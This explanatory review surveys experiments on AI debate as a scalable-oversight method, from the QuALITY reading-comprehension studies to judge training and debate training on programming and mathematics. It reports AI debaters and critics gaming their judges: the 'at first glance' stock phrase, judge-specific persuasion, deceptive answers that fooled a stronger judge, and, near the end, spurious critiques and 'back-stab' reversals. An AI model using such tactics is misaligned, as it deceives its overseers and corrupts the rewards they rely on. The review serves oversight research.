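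Because the debaters weren't trained on verdicts, the debates show that certain lies can win, but not whether training would find those lies or how often they would be rewarded. Irving, replying to Barnes, said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and are required to get the answer right almost every time. She argued that studies that only look for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, which forces each one to be cheap and shallow.

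## Reading-comprehension debates and the effect of more persuasive debaters

Barnes and her team planned to compare judges who read whole debates with judges who read less, but dropped the comparison. Researchers at New York University later ran such comparisons on questions about short stories, and until 2024 most of the evidence on whether debate helps a judge came from that one set of questions.

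Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) published *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 6,000 words, most of them old science-fiction stories. They paid the question writers extra for questions that were hard but fair, and checked for both with two groups of readers. One group read the whole text with no time limit. The other had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a phrase, then five more seconds to answer. If the careful readers agreed on an answer and most of the hurried ones got it wrong, the question went into a hard subset, which makes up half of the set. When new readers later answered the hard questions without a time limit, their majority vote was right 89.1% of the time.

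The careful readers also marked the most tempting wrong option for each question. Researchers can easily turn each question into a debate between the correct answer and that option, in which the debaters read the story but the judge doesn't. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can't already know the answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

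### Short debates that did not help

The first debates on these questions lasted a single turn. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for true or false answers in at most 500 characters each and to pick up to three short supporting passages. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the passages and the story. For comparison, the judges answered other questions with only the story, or with the story and the passages but no arguments.

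Judges answered more accurately when they saw the passages, but adding the arguments didn't help further. About half of the questions had a false answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and passages, and 71.7% with the story, passages and arguments. Longer arguments had a small rhetorical advantage. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for true answers were no longer than arguments for false ones. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

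None of the writers had replied to an opponent's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The true answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the false one says bounty hunters instead of masters. The writer defending the false answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation that its masters only wish to question and examine the passengers.

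Debate depends on this kind of refutation, but it made no measurable difference. The 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. They also gave more wrong answers with arguments (about 20%, against 17%), though that difference disappeared when the team increased the reward for abstaining when unsure. None of these effects of the arguments was statistically significant.

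The two studies are weak evidence against debate, because judges could look at the story and had the selected passages even in the comparison condition. They tested whether an argument adds anything to a few well-chosen quotations that the reader can check.

### Longer debates between skilled people

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judges and gave the debaters more room. Most of their 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge could comment and ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Her score was

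log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the true answer and t is how many times she had asked to continue. The logarithm rewards her for reporting what she really believes, and the small penalty discourages her from prolonging the debate until she has seen most of the story.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, the one-sided comparison that this study introduced. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the team had added the consultancies partway through, when the mix of participants had changed. Judges also needed fewer rounds in debates (2.7 against 4.0) and saw less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, partly because nobody else could supply the passage that a consultant had left out.

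The team then read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often several for each.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
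| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Judges reached the wrong verdict in only about two dozen debates, so 8% is about two debates. This is reassuring about rhetoric in the narrow sense of fine style. But debaters can also exploit a judge's errors by playing to her false intuitions, which contributed to more than a quarter of the wrong verdicts. The judges also began with almost no opinion about the stories, so the study couldn't test what happens when a dishonest debater can appeal to a belief the judge already holds. Michael and colleagues add that there may be better dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

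GPT-4 was also tested as the debater, with human judges. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at arguing for false answers. When it was a consultant, judges were more accurate if it defended the false answer (87%) than if it defended the true one (74%). Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. This suggested that greater skill makes judges more accurate when there is an opponent and less accurate otherwise, but neither change was statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

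### Making AI debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested the idea with AI debaters whose skill they could vary. Two copies of a model, each with access to the story, defended different answers over three rounds, writing about 100 words at a time. The judge was either a person or an AI model.

A simple program searched the story for the exact words of each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. The program could confirm that the words were in the story, but not that the debater had quoted them fairly.

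The researchers strengthened the debaters in two ways, neither of which used the answer key. In the first, called best-of-N, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of its next argument. GPT-4 Turbo, which had not seen the story, read each version next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right. The version that made GPT-4 Turbo most confident in the debater's answer went into the debate. In the second method, a model that had read the story wrote several critiques of a draft argument, GPT-4 Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. Best-of-N produced stronger debaters than critique and revision did.

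Using four different models, the team built 20 debaters and entered them in a tournament on 291 questions. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides. The win rates then went into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and 64% of the time when its rating is 100 points higher. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the true answer and one for the rest. The gap between the two ratings measures how much defending the true answer helps the debater win.

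Debaters did better when they defended the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The team then had copies of the same model debate each other on 400 different questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This also held with two weaker judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although both were less accurate overall.

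Here is how often judges were right with GPT-4 Turbo and best-of-16 on the expert side:

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | not tested | about 92% |

The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The researchers selected judges who agreed with one another and gave good explanations. They didn't select for accuracy, because a developer without an answer key couldn't do so. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly, which suggests that better debaters would have helped.

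A further test with human judges partly supported this. People were less accurate when weaker models debated. But the two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave very similar results with people, even though AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. Different things evidently persuade people and AI judges, so a debater's rating with one doesn't reliably predict how it will do with the other.

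In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code on 40 questions for about $60. GPT-4 Turbo was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% with a debate and 85% with access to the story. With so few questions, each figure could easily be off by several points. The rerun confirms that debate helped on this task, but it left out best-of-N, so it couldn't test whether more persuasive debaters help more.

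### Why accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy

It may sound paradoxical that a judge gets better as the people trying to win her over get better at it, but the rating formula shows how this can happen. Write C for a debater's rating when it defends the true answer and I for its rating when it defends the false one. When two copies debate each other, the true side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400)).

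The judge is right whenever the true side wins, so her accuracy equals the true side's chance of winning. As in the earlier logistic model, this depends only on the gap between C and I. A 200-point gap gives 76% accuracy, and a 300-point gap gives 85%. In the experiment, C rose faster than I, so more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

One plausible cause is that a story may contain a quotation that proves the true answer, but never one that proves a false answer. A debater who writes 16 arguments for the true answer may include such a quotation in one of them. This explanation fits the finding that stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while weaker debaters made up more of theirs.

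Some of the truth advantage may also come from models being reluctant to lie, or unpractised at it, rather than from lies being hard to defend. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, and the models tended to concede when assigned a false answer. Khan and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to prevent this, and chose QuALITY partly because its false answers are plausible enough that models will argue for them. Training a debater to win would reward it for losing its reluctance to lie.

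In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants left the judge less accurate. This follows partly from arithmetic. If a and b are again the shares of true and false answers that the judge accepts, consultants who defend each equally often have a persuasiveness of (a + b)/2, and judge accuracy is (1 + a − b)/2. When a consultant wins 90% of verdicts, the judge must accept at least 80% of the false answers, even if she accepts every true one, so she can be right at most 60% of the time. When a consultant always wins, her accuracy is 50%. Debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because one copy wins whenever the other loses, so their average win rate stays at 50% however skilled they are.

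The AI judge was already close to that ceiling. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by someone who had worked on the human debates, reports that this judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit. In Fleming's figures, which come from consultants without best-of-N, the judge also accepted most answers, including 97.5% of the true ones and 67.5% of the false ones. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the AI judge is therefore partly due to how readily that judge accepted consultants' answers. The 10-point lead with human judges is a fairer measure of what an opponent adds.

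### Debates without hidden text

In most of the disputes that debate is meant for, the judge could see all the evidence but wouldn't know what to make of it. Khan and colleagues had tried debates of this kind first. On nine of ten sets of ordinary test questions with no hidden text, GPT-4 did worse when judging a debate between GPT-4 debaters than a single model did answering alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 debaters on a general-knowledge test. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a good case. Valentine, a co-author, said in an online discussion that these attempts had lasted only a few weeks and weren't strong evidence. He also acknowledged that the team had tested its main finding only on QuALITY.

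A later Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), repeated the comparison on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, as in QuALITY. Five others, including mathematics, logic and science tasks, had no hidden text, and in the ninth the judge and debaters saw the same images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

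Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Whether it also beat a judge working alone depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate slightly improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments could add little, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow them. The informative results on these tasks are therefore those for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

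The link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened too. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters on their opening arguments. All five did better when arguing for the true answer, even on tasks without hidden text. This advantage grew only slightly with debater skill on the hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on the others. Judge accuracy followed the same pattern. However, the debaters' ratings were close together on the tasks without hidden text, so a real trend there would be hard to detect.

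A small replication on school mathematics problems used a wider range of debaters. The researchers produced a wrong answer with a false proof for each of 100 problems and had seven models argue in single-turn debates before four judges. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge working alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

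GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the group, never ranked higher than fifth of the seven debaters, even when GPT-4o was the judge. The much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first with two of the judges, one of which was GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. These rankings suggest that persuasiveness in these debates had little to do with mathematical ability, so there was no reason to expect a more persuasive debater to bring the judge closer to the right answer.

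Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which a debater or consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to training, where a proposer chooses its own answer. These answers were right 88% of the time with hidden text and 84% on the other text tasks. Without an opponent, the judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. That makes a − b close to zero in the earlier formula for the proposer's reward, so training on such verdicts would barely favour true answers. With an opponent, the judges accepted somewhat fewer of the right answers but far fewer of the wrong ones. Debate verdicts might therefore make a better reward than consultancy verdicts, even where debate didn't improve overall accuracy.

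### Hidden evidence and argument

In debates about a story the judge cannot see, debaters provide quotations from the story and arguments about what they mean. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest debater a way to mislead the judge. The team kept the arguments because they make debates more natural for people to read, but debaters could be restricted to quotations.

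Other results fit this. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found that passages helped judges but arguments did not. In Khan and colleagues' survey of human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on quotations. In the Google DeepMind study, judges who read the hidden text did better than those who read a debate about it, even when the judge was a weak model.

Debate did more than supply judges with text. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, but the consultants' judges were still less accurate. The consultancies lacked an opponent to produce the quotation that a dishonest expert would rather leave out. Having someone look for counter-evidence therefore helps, at least when the judge can recognise it.

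A judge can usually evaluate a quote from a story, because a line of dialogue means much the same to her as to the debaters. Evidence that she can see but can't evaluate, such as a subtle step in a proof, is a harder problem. The QuALITY experiments barely test such cases, and the mathematics results give little reason to expect the main QuALITY finding to hold for them.

### Selecting persuasive arguments and training for them

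Nobody trained an AI debater on the verdicts in any of these experiments. Readers of the study by Khan and colleagues objected that best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation, so its good results may not hold for debaters that learn from thousands of verdicts. A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a particular argument always fools the judge, but a model has only a one-in-a-million chance of writing it on each attempt. The chance that it appears among 16 samples is about 16 in a million, so best-of-16 will almost never find it. Reinforcement learning might find it in small steps, with each partial success making the next more likely.

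Valentine replied that best-of-N, with the judge's own model making the selection, is "a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of RL training." He agreed that real training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider range of skill. A later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on QuALITY questions.

It is uncertain how far this moderate pressure to be persuasive went. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gains levelled off after 16 samples, and a debater's rating depended more on its underlying model than on best-of-N or critiques. Much of the main trend therefore compares better models with worse ones, which differ in how well they understand a story as well as in how strongly they were optimized to persuade. Still, accuracy also rose with more samples from the same model. When Kenton and colleagues chose the best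 of four arguments, the debater's rating rose but judge accuracy didn't significantly improve, which they called a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. Four samples may have been too few, and they had the debater's model choose arguments by comparing them directly instead of scoring each one separately.

One result from Khan and colleagues is evidence against judge hacking at this level of pressure. Accuracy improved more when the same model selected the arguments and judged the debate than when a different model selected them. The opposite would be more likely if best-of-N had mainly been finding arguments that exploited the judge's errors. But the other selector, an earlier version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions, strongly favoured whichever answer was in a certain position, so it may just have been bad at choosing arguments.

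The researchers had also corrected some of the judge's errors by hand. AI judges rated debaters higher when they wrote 200 or 300 words than when they wrote 100, so the researchers discarded arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words whenever they could. The judges also tended to prefer the answer in a particular position, so the researchers showed the judge each debate twice, with the answers swapped. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the good results come from a judge whose most obvious weaknesses the debaters could no longer use. Debaters in training would have an incentive to find the weaknesses that remained.

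Valentine thought people who knew they were debating before an AI judge would try strange tactics on it, and he wouldn't have been surprised if persuasiveness and accuracy were then no longer linked. He didn't consider this a serious objection to debate, because the AI models of the time were much more vulnerable to odd attacks than people are. But in most training experiments the judge is an AI model, so its weaknesses would affect what the debaters learn even if no person shares them.

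## Training the judge and teaching it to check claims

A developer who worries that debaters will exploit the judge's errors can try to train the judge to make fewer of them. This requires debates for which someone already knows the right verdict.

### Learning from debates with known answers

The simplest method is supervised learning. A judge model reads a debate and gives each answer a probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the probability of the true answer. After many debates, the model should rely more on features that are more common in arguments for true answers, and less on features that are just as common in arguments for false ones.

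Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, tried this with models based on Claude 2, using QuALITY questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. The judge trained alongside the debaters on 1,586 questions with known answers. Copies of the judge from the start, middle and end of training then assessed the same collection of debaters on 500 new questions, and were right 73.1%, 74.7% and 77.7% of the time. Another judge, which trained on the same questions but never read arguments, stayed at about 67% on the new ones. So the main judge got better at using arguments, not just at guessing which answers tend to be true.

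Training the judge also removed a trick that the debaters had learned in early runs with an untrained judge. They would begin the case for a false answer by conceding that the true one might look correct "at first glance". The judge favoured arguments that used this phrase, so training reinforced it. Radhakrishnan doesn't explain why training the judge fixed this, but the phrase probably appeared mostly in arguments for false answers, so a judge trained on the correct answers would learn to count it against the debater. A stock phrase is about the easiest trick for a judge to learn to recognise, though, and Radhakrishnan expected that judge hacking would still need watching.

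The trained judge also handled unequal debaters better, although a large difference in strength still made it much less accurate. When the debaters were evenly matched, stronger debaters didn't clearly help the judge. Radhakrishnan thought the most likely reason was the models' limited ability.

### Why the judge's confidence matters

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters in training because the judge's confidence often serves as the reward. A judge that assigns 99% confidence whenever it leans towards one side gives a debater the same reward for a slight advantage as for a decisive quotation.

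In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained the judge first. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it. Since consultants defend the true answer only half the time, a calibrated judge should give them an average probability of 50%. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,611 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies, using the human judges' verdicts and confidence as labels. This made it more accurate and better calibrated in both formats. But roughly 10% of the human verdicts it learned to imitate were wrong.

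An overly trusting judge, like the one Khan and colleagues used, makes consultancy look worse than it is. Suppose a judge gives 90% confidence to a consultant who argues for the true answer and 70% to one who argues for the false answer. It accepts both, so it is right only half the time, even though it responds to the evidence. A developer could still get the right answer by picking the answer with the higher confidence.

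To find out how much of debate's lead remains with a better judge, Arnesen and colleagues compared four formats, averaging over models from different stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, read separately, with the judge's confidence combined | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

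Debate beats ordinary consultancy by nine points here, but seven of them come from letting the judge compare a case for each answer. At most two come from letting the debaters reply to each other, and those may be partly because debaters and consultants were trained separately.

### Training debaters against a calibrated judge

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate earlier debates, then trained by self-play with a form of preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs.

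1. At some point in a debate, the model writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
2. It plays out the rest of the debate after each one, and the judge gives its final confidence in that side.
3. The training algorithm makes the speech that led to higher confidence more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The standard version of the method records only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's average final confidence is r₀ after one speech and r₁ after the other, the model trains towards preferring the first with probability

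1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

This comes to 80% for confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, and 52% for 0.61 and 0.60, so the model learns a lot from a large difference and almost nothing from a tiny one. The sizes of the differences are meaningful only if the judge is reasonably well calibrated.

The researchers tested models from different stages of training on 433 new questions. Self-play raised the debater's expected win rate against the others from 31% to 67%. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the fully trained debater met than when two copies of the initial one did (p < 10⁻⁶). Neither the debaters nor the judge saw the true answers during training. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

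The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial one. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The researchers also had GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, assess the same models. Its win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's for the debaters, but only 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters had mostly learned things that also persuade another judge, whereas the consultants seem to have learned partly what works on one particular judge, which is a mild form of judge hacking.

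A version with only one speech per side gives some evidence that this difference comes from training with an opponent. Neither side can reply in this version, so a debate and a pair of consultancies look the same to the judge. Even so, in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with models trained as debaters.

The improvement is small, but it came from a small model and a short training run. As in the earlier QuALITY experiments, much of the gain may come from the extra quotations rather than better arguments. The judge was also no more accurate after two turns than after one, so there is little sign that it benefited from refutations.

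### Checking a critic's claims

When the judge can see all the evidence, the critic can still help by pointing out where to look. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic from the same model decided whether to agree with it. A weaker judge read their exchange and ruled on the solution. They compared this with an open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution.

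Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could achieve good accuracy by accepting every answer. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.375.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points, where 100 is a perfect score, and the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

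| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

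In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking claims after the critic joined in. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic present. It tended to summarise and weigh what the critic said instead of testing it.

Two programming problems show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The critic pointed out that with three nodes the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would also accept 3 or 4. The judge made up a test case, traced the program through it and rejected the solution, which it had accepted without a critic. In the other problem, the critic correctly said that the program fails when the input is zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table incorrectly claiming that the program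 handles zero as a special case, and accepted the wrong solution with 99% confidence.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. These errors fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers, with little change in how often judges rejected correct ones. For the larger Qwen pairing, the published figures imply that the judge accepted about 61% of wrong answers in consultancy and 33% in debate, while accepting about 95% of correct answers in both. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, a − b in the earlier formula for the proposer's reward, rises from about 34 points to 62. A proposer trained on these verdicts would have a much stronger incentive to be right, at least until the debaters changed in response.

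Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first assessment. This fits the self-play result, although rebuttals might still be useful during training in ways that a test of fixed models can't detect.

### How secure the explanation is

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In every pairing, the two conditions were also either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic would help a judge that doesn't check claims, or whether checking would help when the critic is no better than the judge.

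The evidence that the judges check claims is also shaky. The figures come from transcript labels that a single AI model produced and no human verified. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on the same research, reports that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. Even so, the team concluded that much of the judging was probably "just rubber stamping". Such a judge does well with a good critic but would give little protection against one that learns to bluff.

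The critic had no incentive to bluff in this experiment, because it could agree with the proposer and both could succeed. Julian Michael, who co-wrote the self-play study, objected in the comments that the setup was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. In response to the second, they reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings.

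The post adds three pairings on mathematics problems, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence of its own answer had lowered the judge's score, and the critic only brought it back to about where it started.

Telling a judge to check claims doesn't reliably improve its judgments. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example themselves, and some judges responded by inventing errors. The Qwen judge rejected one working program over a bug that an earlier line of the code ruled out, even though the proposer and critic had both said the program worked. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the same judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy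 and barely changed in debate, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. Part of debate's original lead with this judge therefore came from instructions that had lowered its score in consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions.

A stronger judge reduced debate's lead further, to only 3.3 points when Qwen3.5-122B was both judge and debater under the original instructions, because the judge needed less help. Debate has the most to offer when the critic has much more knowledge than the judge, but that same gap may leave the judge unable to check the critic's claims. Developers can at least measure the gap before training by comparing the critic and judge on a small set of questions with known answers.

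### When the debaters keep learning

A developer who has the answer to a question can reward a proposer for getting it right without a debate. Training a judge is therefore useful only if what it learns carries over to questions without known answers. Radhakrishnan proposed a good test of this: train the judge and debaters on several kinds of task, freeze the judge, and keep training the debaters on a new kind of task for which only the researchers have the answers. The experiments above tested judges on new questions, but of much the same kind. Judges may well do worse on other kinds, because the questions with known answers are mostly those that people have managed to settle. A judge could learn from them that the more familiar answer is usually right, which would be a bad lesson for the questions that debate is meant for.

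A frozen judge also gives the debaters a fixed target. In their study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues froze the judge and wrote that they expect judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters. Even a judge that is highly accurate before training may be hacked. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then used their scores as a fixed reward for training other models, without debate. Judges that reasoned before scoring did only a little better on a standard test than judges that didn't, but they had very different effects in training. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges soon got higher scores from their own judge and lower scores from the stronger one. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from both, because they had learned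 to write deceptive answers that also fooled the stronger judge.

The alternative is to keep retraining the judge, as Radhakrishnan did. Outside debate, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that updating the reward model at every step made it harder to exploit. The researchers trained it on correct solutions to mathematics problems paired with corrupted versions of those solutions. But they needed reference answers to identify the correct solutions, and for one small model the average gain in accuracy was only 0.54%.

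Each retrained judge closes some loopholes and gives the debaters a reason to look for others. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a similar cycle over four rounds with very small models. In each round they collected fresh preferences on the latest outputs, retrained the model that predicts those preferences, and trained the answering model against it again. Exploitation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. But the gains faded after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth whatever they tried. Answering models that continued from their previous versions often failed to recover from early exploitation, so restarting from the original model was safer. Four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining exploitation would eventually disappear, and larger models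 might find loopholes faster.

Wolf and colleagues could simulate the fresh preferences with a larger model, but a real developer would have to get them from people. *Empirical Progress on Debate* expects debate to need as much investment in human feedback as developers already put into ordinary training on human ratings. It also suggests that judges enforce norms, for example by accepting arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, with the opponent pointing out violations. Money alone won't solve the problem, because on the hardest questions the people who label the debates can't tell which side is right either.

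## Critics that learned to bluff in debates about mathematics

In the QuALITY experiments, the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the results couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate. In *Research update*, a 2026 progress report, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a model that chose its own answers. It got better at mathematics, but it also learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

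### Two debate formats and two judges

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In a second set of runs, the judge was the same Qwen model that the debaters started from.

In the two-turn format, the proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn format adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic. The proposer gains when the judge accepts the solution, and the critic gains when the judge rejects it.

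Wells and colleagues compared both formats with consultancy, which they expected to do worst, and with training that rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, which they expected to do best. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy on new questions rose in all four runs, and the two debate formats scored between consultancy and training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly before training, so a critic had little to add.

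The ranking with the Llama judge is weak evidence that debate beats consultancy. It comes from a single random seed, so another run might order the methods differently. The team also put more work into the prompts for debate than the prompts for consultancy, and didn't try a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains.

### How the critic won

In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

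Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. They call these attacks spurious critiques. In a typical one, the critic said that the solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". That complaint is hard to refute because almost any written solution leaves out some steps, and a weak judge may not know which omissions matter.

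In the four-turn format, the critic learned a second trick, which the team calls a back-stab. In its first critique, it said that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. In the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, the critic said that the solution was incorrect. The last speaker in Kovařík and Carey's model could win by revealing one more fact, but this critic only needed to reverse its verdict.

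Wells and colleagues blame the debate's rules more than the judge's weakness, since the same behaviour swayed both judges. The first flaw they point to is that the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by honestly agreeing with a correct one. The second is that the critic speaks last in both formats.

They suggest two repairs, neither of which they had tested. One is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. This would discourage bluffing, but somebody has to decide whether the critique was spurious, and the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the critic can also try to persuade it not to apply the penalty.

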